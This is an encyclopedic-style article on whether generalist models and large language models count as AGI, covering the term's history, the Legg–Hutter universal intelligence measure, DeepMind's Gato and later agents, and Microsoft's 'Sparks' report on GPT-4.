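# Claims that generalist AI models and large language models have achieved AGI

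## What "general" meant when the term AGI was coined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general rather than narrow intelligence. Since 2022, researchers and company leaders have said that several AI systems are AGI or nearly so, while other experts have disagreed. OpenAI renewed the debate on September 3, 2026, when it released its model Astra and said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. George Musser collected reactions in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's models don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system should not need to learn from the entire internet. They could agree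 on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they interpret "general" differently.

There was a similar dispute earlier, in 2023, after Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), both sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

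### Narrow AI and the search for a name

A narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

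The founders of AI wanted to build a thinking machine. This proved very hard, and most of the field moved to problems in single domains in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Pei Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated 2026). By the late 1990s, some computer scientists were fed up with this narrower focus. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as their attempt to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that dismissed everyone else's work as frivolous. She notes that much of that work later contributed to machine intelligence.

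*Nanotechnology and International Security* contains the first known use of the term. Mark Gubrud, a University of Maryland researcher worried about arms races, wrote it in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed," can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine and planning a battle. He did not require the systems to be conscious or to resemble the brain. He cared about whether they could replace people, because a war machine that needs no people can start without delay or resistance.

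The people who made the term popular didn't know about Gubrud. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told the story in 2013, in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, and said he had found that the phrase lacked pizazz. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he lists its advantages over "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needlessly disparaging label for a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. "General" also recalled the g factor, or general factor, which is the single statistical dimension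 that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many mental tests.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) appeared between 2005 and 2007, with Goertzel's memory, Wang's memory and the copyright page differing on the date. It gave what the editors called a loose meaning of the term, in which an AGI has some self-understanding and control over itself, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve "new problems that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Learning is an important part of this definition. The editors discuss the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle them. Although it solved several kinds of puzzle, they did not consider it general, partly because it learned nothing.

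In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), a chapter in the same book, Peter Voss went further, arguing that one crucial measure of general intelligence is "its ability to acquire knowledge and skills ...". He had in mind projects that filled huge databases with facts and coded skills by hand. If AGI was possible at all, he thought, much of this effort would be wasted, because an AGI would learn the facts by itself. Today's language models are not fully comparable to those projects, since nobody enters their knowledge by hand. But doubts about stored competence as a measure of general intelligence were there from the start, twenty years before anyone applied them to chatbots.

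None of these people thought generality meant being able to do everything. Wang and Goertzel, introducing the papers from a 2006 workshop, wrote that an AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", and Wang still quotes that line to critics who attack the stronger claim that an AGI can do everything. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. He and Pennachin call even human intelligence "not all that general", because people are quick at seeing, talking and dealing with one another but slow and clumsy at estimating abstract probabilities. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further. She told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities and these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly. Her objection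 counts against the idea of one all-purpose faculty, but not against Goertzel's position, which requires only that some systems be more general than others.

He restated that position in a 2014 survey of the field, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reproduces his wording, in which general intelligence involves achieving a variety of goals and carrying out a variety of tasks in a variety of contexts and environments. A generally intelligent system should also "handle problems and situations quite different from those anticipated by its creators".

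### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, also tried to quantify intelligence. He and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychology and computer science and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and so on without end. Almost any game, exam or job fits this format. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs from one environment to the next, so the agent has to find out. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

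Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1;
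- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer able to run any program;
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each additional bit of complexity, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

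Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities made up to keep the arithmetic simple. One rewards pressing two buttons alternately, another rewards guessing the tosses of a biased coin, and the third rewards winning at chess. A specialist agent plays perfect chess and can do nothing else. A generalist agent learns simple patterns fairly well and plays chess badly.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
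|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Biased coin | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 1/64, or about 0.016. The generalist scores 0.6/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.227, more than fourteen times as much. Real chess takes far more than six bits to describe, so a real chess specialist would score even lower. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below an almost trivial program. The program keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, repeats the best one 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random.

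No program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate a real system's score on this measure. Legg and Joel Veness worked on estimating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights.

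The reference machine causes more trouble, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) cites the result that a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. In the toy case, if the machine has chess practically built in, chess might have complexity 1 while the buttons take 6 bits and the coin 7. The specialist then scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.064. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, and a small number for reasonable machines. That is true, but the bits are in an exponent, so moving chess from 6 bits to 1 multiplied its weight by 32. The formula also doesn't define a reasonable machine, so whoever applies it has to decide.

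The formula also places no limits on what goes on inside the agent, which matters more for the later dispute about language models than any of the features above. An agent that started with all the right moves stored and one that worked them out on the spot can get the same score. Legg and Hutter, however, write that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and that intelligence seems to be adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows. The equation only partly captures this, because it rewards fast learning where slow learning would forfeit reward but does not account for how much the agent knew beforehand.

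### Three readings of "general"

The early texts contain at least three ideas of generality, often in the same sentence. Mixing them caused no problems while no existing system was general in any of these senses.

Breadth of performance is the number and variety of tasks a system performs well, regardless of how it acquired the ability. Gubrud's definition is mostly about breadth, since a machine that can stand in for people everywhere meets it no matter how it was developed.

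Transfer means doing better on a new task because of what was learned on other tasks. Wang and Goertzel treat it as close to central in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), where intelligence includes the ability "to broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas". Goertzel's requirement that a system handle situations its creators did not anticipate also concerns transfer.

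Skill-acquisition efficiency is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Voss described a similar idea in 2002, and the AI researcher François Chollet later based a definition of intelligence on it.

A system can be strong in one of breadth, transfer and skill-acquisition efficiency but weak in another. Suppose two programs each play fifty board games at the level of a decent club player, but one practised a million rounds of every game and the other practised twenty. They have equal breadth. If the first program plays a fifty-first game better than it would have without practising the other fifty, it shows transfer. If it then needs another million rounds to reach club level and the second program needs twenty, the second has far higher skill-acquisition efficiency, provided that its designers had not built more knowledge of games into it. Otherwise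 the comparison is worthless, because built-in knowledge can look exactly like quick learning.

In a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, Agüera y Arcas based the case for AGI on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. This is an argument from breadth and transfer. Bach told Musser that he wants a system "much more compact than us" that has read far less and learns much better. This is a demand for efficiency, which a model doesn't meet by doing more tasks.

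Bach objects to the computing power that models use on simple queries as well as to the amount of text they were trained on. From the beginning, Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, isn't intelligent, although it can solve any problem at least as well as any finite program. Goertzel and Pennachin found this odd and suggested calling the quality Wang described "efficient intelligence". In their example, a program that scores 500 on some future computer IQ test while running on 5,000 machines has more intelligence but less efficient intelligence than one that scores 100 on a single machine.

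Wang distinguishes three meanings of "general" according to which problems a system must handle. A general system might have to solve every problem humans can solve, or every computable problem, as in the theory behind AIXI. Or it might only have to be able to *try* any problem that someone can state to it, which is the standard he applies to his own reasoning system, NARS. He traces many current arguments about language models to the human-solvable version, which he describes as intuitive and widely accepted. Critics find that version too centred on people and on outward behaviour.

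### Generality and level of performance

How well a system performs is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, while the first large language models, in Agüera y Arcas's view, were barely articulate but general. Goertzel distinguished "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence" in a paper for the 2010 AGI conference, and Google DeepMind researchers later used the same distinction in a grid of "levels of AGI".

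Some definitions combine range with level of ability. Gubrud's requires a machine that rivals the human brain, so it sets a level as well as a range. OpenAI's charter does the same with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goertzel and Pennachin, by contrast, rejected the label "Human-Level Intelligence" because people's competence varies so much across tasks that a human level is hard to define for a machine built differently. The Legg–Hutter formula combines range and level by adding the scores from all environments into one number. In the toy case, an agent that alternates the buttons perfectly and does nothing else scores 0.25 and narrowly beats the generalist. Having only three environments exaggerates the effect, but a single total can never show whether it came from range or excellence.

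The two dimensions also compete for resources. Voss observed that, all else being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases.

People often confuse level of ability with generality when they talk about current models. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do on his own and only does it faster. Taken alone, this remark is about level, and a system could be fully general without being better than Goertzel. He also says Astra lacks a creative spark, which is more relevant to generality. Similarly, a superhuman result in one field is little evidence of generality until someone looks at what else the system can do.

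### How a language model learns

Judging a large language model (LLM) on transfer or efficiency requires knowing what it learned and when. An LLM is a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

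Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The weights start out random. The training software feeds the network passages from a large, varied collection of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right token more probable. After trillions of comparisons, the network has learned grammar and a good deal about the world, because predicting how a sentence ends often requires knowledge of its subject. For this reason, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes the others achievable. The link is looser in people, since some patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. He accepts this but replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in LLMs.

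Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on examples of a particular task. To make a model summarise medical records, for example, a developer trains it on records paired with good summaries, which changes its weights again. Developers use similar methods to make a model follow instructions and converse. They also use a form of reinforcement learning, letting models attempt problems in mathematics or programming and adjusting the weights to favour successful attempts.

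In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in the user's input, without any change to its weights. For example, a user might invent a rule for forming plurals, give three made-up nouns with their plurals, and then ask for the plural of a fourth. A capable model applies the rule immediately. Because the weights haven't changed, the rule is lost when the session ends unless other software stores it and feeds it back in next time.

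Wang and Goertzel's phrase "given proper experience" is ambiguous when applied to LLMs. If pretraining counts as experience, an LLM starts every task with more of it than a person could gather in many lifetimes, and its wide competence might reflect good learning or merely the amount of text it was trained on. If only the examples in the input count, some models learn new tasks from remarkably little experience. Voss complained in 2002 about systems that did all their learning in one batch and could hardly add to it afterwards. In the standard design, an LLM gets its lasting knowledge from this kind of batch training and does not retain what it learns incrementally, in context.

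## Gato: one network trained on 604 tasks

In May 2022 the AI company DeepMind presented Gato, a neural network that can play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained this multitask generalist model on 604 tasks with a single set of weights. Researchers had often used one network design for many tasks, but they usually trained a separate copy for each. Within days of the announcement, people were arguing about whether Gato was a step towards AGI.

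### How Gato works

Reed and colleagues applied the next-token prediction of language models to games and robots by converting nearly everything Gato receives or produces into tokens.

- **Text:** The software splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 and gives each piece a number from 0 to 31,999.
- **Images:** It cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A small image-processing network converts every square into a list of numbers that the main network can read.
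- **Button presses:** Each becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- **Continuous values:** Joint angles and torques (the turning forces that motors apply) can take any value in a range, so the software rounds them to one of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

Suppose a robot's next action is a torque of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The software divides the scale into 1,024 equal bins, each about 0.002 wide. The torque falls in bin 665, counting from 0, because (0.3 + 1)/2 × 1,024 = 665.6. The software then adds 32,000, so that the number doesn't overlap with the text vocabulary, and gets token 32,665. When Gato produces this token, the software reverses the steps and sends the motor a torque of about 0.3.

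Sensor readings can lie far outside the range from −1 to 1, so the software first compresses them:

F(x) = sgn(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(256 × 100 + 1)

Here x is the reading and sgn(x) is its sign. Actions don't need this step because they already lie in the right range. The formula distinguishes small readings more finely than large ones. A reading of 5 becomes log 501 / log 25,601, or about 0.612, which is then converted to token 32,825. A reading of 6 becomes token 32,834, while readings of 200 and 201 both become token 33,011.

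The software then lines up the tokens in order of time, with the observations at each moment followed by a separator and the action taken. This sequence goes into a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, with about 1.2 billion weights. Training minimises

loss = −Σ m(l) × log p(s(l) | s(1), …, s(l−1))

where s(l) is the token at position l, p is the probability the network gave it, and m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and other observations. In other words, Gato learns to predict what someone would write or do next, but not what it would see next.

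Gato learned its control tasks by imitation, usually of other programs, and did no trial and error of its own. For training data, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents, most of which had learned a single task or family of tasks by reinforcement learning, and kept the episodes that reached at least 80 percent of the expert's performance. Control tasks supplied about 85 percent of the training mix, and text and images supplied the rest.

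Different tasks can look identical at the start. A robot arm facing three coloured blocks might have to put red on blue or blue on green, and Gato gets no label identifying the task. Reed and colleagues therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from another episode of the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, where the goal is often visible. In tests, they normally prompted Gato with the opening of a successful demonstration, and it continued with the same task.

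### Scores on the trained tasks

Reed and colleagues scored each control task on a scale from 0 percent, the result of acting at random, to 100 percent, the expert's result. If random play earns 10 points in a game and the expert earns 110, a program that earns 60 scores 50 percent. Gato scored over 50 percent on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters.

The 604 tasks are less varied than the number suggests. They appear to consist of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images, and the latter have no expert score. DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments seen in the first person, accounts for 254 tasks, most of them on handmade maps that hardly change except for details such as wall colours and lighting. Four versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, in which programs move simulated bodies, account for another 110. Gato's average score also differed widely between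 families of tasks:

| Family of tasks | Tasks | Average score (% of expert) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following written instructions in a grid) | 46 | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68.0 |
| Control Suite, given joint positions and similar data | 30 | 63.6 |
| Classic Atari games | 51 | 30.9 |
| Control Suite, given only images | 28 | 26.3 |

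Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. The team thought a larger network might close the gap, but they had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

The robot results were better. The arm had 20 seconds to put a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one, and the blocks had shapes that were not in the training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2 percent of attempts, compared with 49 percent for an earlier system built only for stacking. Its success rate ranged from 24.5 to 76.5 percent depending on the shapes.

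Gato's language was poor. Reed and colleagues picked the sample conversations by hand and still described the replies as "often superficial or factually incorrect". Some of its image captions, which were not hand-picked, are odd. Its captions for one photograph described a man biting a kite on a construction site, a big truck in the middle of a road, and a truck with a kite painted on its back.

### Learning a task outside the training data

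The results so far, apart from those on new block shapes and photographs, are for tasks that Gato had trained on. The stronger evidence about generality comes from four tasks that Reed and colleagues left out of the training data: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, an assembly job for a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in the right order in DeepMind Lab, and the Atari game Boxing. All four came from families of tasks in Gato's training data, which included 51 other classic Atari games.

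Ideally, Gato would have learned new tasks from a demonstration in the prompt. But it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image can take up more than a hundred. In early trials on new environments, a prompt made no significant difference. Prompts helped Gato identify a task it already knew, but there was no sign that it could learn a new one from them.

The team then fine-tuned networks on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of each new task. To find out which earlier training helped, they compared networks pretrained on all the data, only on tasks from the same family, only on text and images, or not at all. They used networks with 364 million weights, about a third of Gato's size, to save computing power.

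| New task | Best preparation | Effect of pretraining only on text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | All data, followed by the same family | No benefit |
| Assembly | All data, by a smaller margin | Harmful |
| Apples in order | The same family was enough | Helpful |
| Boxing | No pretraining | No benefit |

The pole and assembly tasks are evidence of transfer, since adding data from other families gave better results than related tasks alone. The apple task shows transfer from related tasks and some from pictures and text, perhaps because DeepMind Lab looks fairly natural. However, even a network trained only on other Atari games seemed to learn Boxing less well than one that started from random weights. Reed and colleagues suspected that Boxing looked too different from the rest of the data. They also cited earlier work that found Atari games transfer badly because their visuals,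 controls and strategies differ so much.

The team trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger ones scored better on the trained tasks after seeing the same amount of data. This could simply mean that a larger network has room for more skills. A more informative comparison tested how the networks adapted to a simulated version of block stacking, and the larger ones generally needed fewer new demonstrations. That is an improvement in skill-acquisition efficiency, at least if pretraining counts as prior knowledge that all three shared. But three sizes and one kind of task are weak evidence for a forecast about much larger networks.

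Gato's most impressive result came from the real robot. In all of Gato's robot training, the arm had stacked red blocks on blue ones, so Reed and colleagues tested whether it could learn to stack blue on green. They trained Gato further on 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect, and some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

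Previous experience clearly helped with the robot, but the benefit seems to have come mostly from experience with robots rather than from Gato's breadth. In a further experiment in simulation, a network pretrained only on block stacking adapted better overall to new block shapes than one pretrained on the full mix. The team concluded that Gato might not be using what it learned from text when it adapted to robotics.

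### "The Game is Over!"

Reed and colleagues called Gato a generalist agent, not an AGI. They wrote that no agent could be expected to excel at every imaginable control task, and proposed that a larger version could become "a useful general-purpose agent".

Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the project, made a bolder claim. A writer for The Next Web, a technology news site, had published an opinion piece doubting that Gato was even a small step toward AGI. De Freitas replied on Twitter on May 14, 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He predicted that solving the remaining problems of scale would deliver AGI. When another researcher asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, he answered "Far still." Cuthbertson (2022), in *‘The Game is Over’*, included that answer, but the article's headline was that DeepMind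 was on the verge of human-level AI.

De Freitas meant more than adding weights. His list of things to improve included memory, speed, safety, more kinds of input and "innovative data". This makes his forecast more plausible but harder to test, because almost any later advance could confirm it if better memory and new kinds of data count as scale.

The Next Web's writer compared Gato to a games console that can store 600 games, and called it a bundle of narrow models. That is wrong as a description of the software, because Gato is a single model with one set of weights. The writer also argued that a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training. This standard is too strict, since people also build on what they have learned. The comparison is more useful for asking whether learning some tasks helps Gato learn others, since owning 600 games doesn't help a console run the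 next one. Training on other tasks did help Gato with the pole and the assembly job, so the comparison fails there, but it fits the Boxing result well.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the whole approach in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He used "Alt Intelligence" to mean substituting huge amounts of data, often derived from human behaviour, for intelligence. He granted that this was worth exploring and that Gato could do things across text, images and action that no AI had done before. But he thought that Gato shared the unreliability of other large models, which could perform brilliantly one moment and show no understanding the next, and that success on some problems did not guarantee success on all of them. He expected progress towards AGI to require ideas from the study of human thinking.

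Errors show that a system is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about whether it is general. Under Goertzel's old distinction between generality and degree of intelligence, a system can be general and bad at most things. Gato was also a small test of scaling. It had 1.18 billion weights, compared with 175 billion for the language model GPT-3, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind*, so neither its clumsy conversation nor its successes were much guide to what a larger version could do. Murray Shanahan, another DeepMind scientist, wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," and saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalisation. Marcus has continued his campaign, publishing *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* about three and a half years later.

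Some people called Gato an AGI. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *A Generalist Agent*, one commenter asked whether the label would be fair and another replied, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI." A sceptic answered that Gato only mimicked, and could not imagine the results of different actions and use them to extend its abilities. The sceptic added that if a larger Gato became more capable, most of the added intelligence would come from the demonstrations. An opponent countered that a network with fixed weights can still learn while it runs. Some language models do this, but Gato showed no sign of it in trials with prompts in new environments.

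Another commenter proposed a better approach than arguing over the label, which was to test whether Gato learns a new task faster than an agent trained only for that task. In the blue-on-green experiment, it did. Whether training on hundreds of unrelated tasks helps more than training on a few related ones is a separate question, which researchers have revisited with each later generation of agents.

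### Transfer in later agents

RoboCat, which DeepMind presented in June 2023, used Gato's architecture but dropped the conversation and the Atari games. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, trained it on 240 tasks for robot arms, some real and some simulated, and showed it a picture of the finished job instead of a demonstration. On a smaller set of stacking and building tasks, RoboCat outperformed a network of the same size trained only on those tasks. The additional tasks helped RoboCat, whereas Gato had done worse on Atari than a specialist, but RoboCat's tasks were much more similar to one another than Gato's.

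RoboCat also shows that two systems with similar scores on familiar tasks can differ greatly in how well they learn new ones. On a benchmark of stacking familiar shapes, RoboCat averaged 80 percent and Gato 78 percent. On the new blue-on-green task, even the RoboCat network with the smaller training set reached 88 percent after 500 demonstrations, compared with Gato's 60 percent.

The network trained on the smaller set failed completely on a new kind of robot arm with a three-fingered hand until it was fine-tuned on examples. The full RoboCat could lift a gear with the new hand in 56 percent of attempts after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, and in 86 percent after fine-tuning on 1,000.

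By 2025 DeepMind was building its robot models on Gemini, its general model for text and images. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, trained one model on data from a pair of small robot arms, a pair of larger industrial arms and a humanoid. They then tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's data. The model completed some of these without further training, while models trained on data from a single robot did poorly. This goes beyond what RoboCat could do with its new arm, but the test was easier in one respect, because the model had already been trained on other tasks with all three robots.

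The team also separated the effect of more data from that of Motion Transfer, a training method meant to learn what different robots' movements have in common. For the small arms, which already had plenty of data, adding recordings from other robots helped little without Motion Transfer. The humanoid had the least data and gained the most from other robots' recordings, but the method helped it less, which the team suggested was because its body was too different from theirs. As with Boxing, transfer was weaker when the new case was less like the old ones.

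SIMA 2, an agent for 3D video games, can be used to test whether general knowledge transfers to action. It is a Gemini model trained further on recordings of people playing, and it sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse as a person would. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) first tried ordinary Gemini models on the games. The smaller model succeeded in 3.2 percent of tasks and the larger in 7.0 percent, so broad knowledge from text and pictures was not enough to play the games well.

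After training, SIMA 2 could also play games it had never played before. It succeeded at 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while its predecessor, which lacked Gemini's knowledge, succeeded at two. Gemini's training data probably included a good deal about Minecraft, which is widely covered online, but SIMA 2 also beat its predecessor in ASKA, a much newer Viking survival game. On their first attempts, people who had never played these games succeeded in about 19 percent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 percent of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team thought the agent was approaching a beginner's level, but warned against reading too much into the comparison. They had to restrict it to first attempts because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks.

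SIMA 2 can also improve at a new game. In ASKA, one Gemini model set it tasks, another graded its attempts, and the team retrained it on the results. At first it succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually passed the success threshold on all of them, with a higher average score than experienced players. This partly answers the complaint that such agents can only copy demonstrations. SIMA 2 still learns more slowly than a human beginner, because it needs repeated rounds of practice and retraining.

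After learning its new skills, SIMA 2 scored about 8 percent lower than the original model on a programming test, 15 percent lower on a mathematics test and 20 percent lower on a science test, even though the SIMA Team had mixed ordinary Gemini data into the training to prevent forgetting. The team called the losses minor, but the drop in science is substantial, and these results show no sign that learning to act made the model better at reasoning.

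DeepMind's robot models have since become broader. Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, controls a humanoid's whole body and lets robots work as a team, though its dexterity still lags (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*). In November 2026, Carolina Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced a successor as the company's most capable model of this type. Its aims include faster learning (InfoQ, 2026, *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous*), which matters more to the dispute about generality than controlling more limbs.

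### What a multitask score table can show

Gato's scores are good evidence of breadth because they show that one set of weights can hold hundreds of skills in very different settings. This was uncertain in 2022, since training on one task can damage performance on another.

A console loaded with the original expert programs would have scored 100 percent on every control task in the table, well above Gato, without being able to learn anything. Adding more trained tasks to the table would not distinguish such a console from a system that can learn. To measure transfer, researchers have to leave a task out of training and count how many demonstrations the system needs to learn it, compared with an identical network that lacks the other training. They also have to state how different the new task is from the old ones.

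## The "Sparks" report: demonstrations with GPT-4

In March 2023, ten months after Gato, Sébastien Bubeck and a team at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report of about 155 pages on OpenAI's new language model GPT-4. DeepMind had scored Gato on hundreds of tasks, but Bubeck's team mostly printed individual exchanges with GPT-4 and discussed them. Like a case report in medicine, such an exchange can show that a result is possible, but not how often it occurs or what causes it.

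### Early access and the decision against benchmarks

Microsoft was a close partner of OpenAI and had invested $13 billion in the company. Some Microsoft researchers could use GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Their version handled only text. It also had not been fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2023. The team spent several months documenting the model's behavior.

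On Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast (2023), Bubeck explained why the Microsoft team put little weight on standard benchmarks. His main worry was contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. The team didn't know what text OpenAI had used. Google had hidden a code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, to guard against this problem, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that the whole benchmark was in its training data. The code proves only that some text containing it was there, but that is enough to make the scores suspect.

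Bubeck also thought the benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and badly suited to open-ended work. A model's film review, for instance, may differ from the one in the answer key because it is better. Exams for people also leave out some abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 scored higher in a mock Amazon interview for software engineers than every human user of the practice website. Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it, because GPT-4 would not remember today's work tomorrow, and interviewers don't check for that ability.

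The team therefore looked for difficult, creative questions whose answers were not online. This made it less likely that GPT-4 was repeating an answer, but a question that seems new to the person asking it can still closely resemble others in trillions of words of text. Other researchers later tested this possibility with controlled experiments.

### The claim and the borrowed definition

The report made claims of different strengths. An online review, *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial*, reprints the abstract, in which Bubeck and his co-authors wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. They also made the weaker claim that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM were more generally intelligent than earlier AI. The strongest claim, that "GPT-4 attains a form of general intelligence", appears in WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's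 Researchers Find Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). A reader can easily accept that GPT-4 was more general than an earlier system such as Deep Blue and still reject the other two claims.

The team argued that GPT-4 could handle mathematics, programming, vision, medicine, law and psychology, that it could solve new and difficult tasks in these fields without special prompting, and that it came close to human performance. (A text-only model can show some visual ability by writing code for a drawing.) As with Gato, breadth alone would not distinguish GPT-4 from an enormous store of answers, so the argument depends heavily on how new the tasks were.

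Bubeck's team took its definition of intelligence from a public statement that 52 researchers, many of them psychologists, signed in 1994. The statement describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The team chose topics that roughly covered this list. Mathematics and programming tested reasoning and abstraction, while games and software tools tested planning and, to some extent, learning. The team defined AGI as a system with broad abilities of this kind, including learning from experience, at or above the human level, as Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) noted.

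Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 had an obvious gap by that definition. When his interviewer distinguished "lowercase" AGI from the capitalised kind, he placed GPT-4 in the lowercase category because it lacked memory and could not easily learn new concepts. Someone who taught it to use a new piece of software would have to explain everything again the next day. He thought it would qualify as capitalised AGI if it had memory and could learn.

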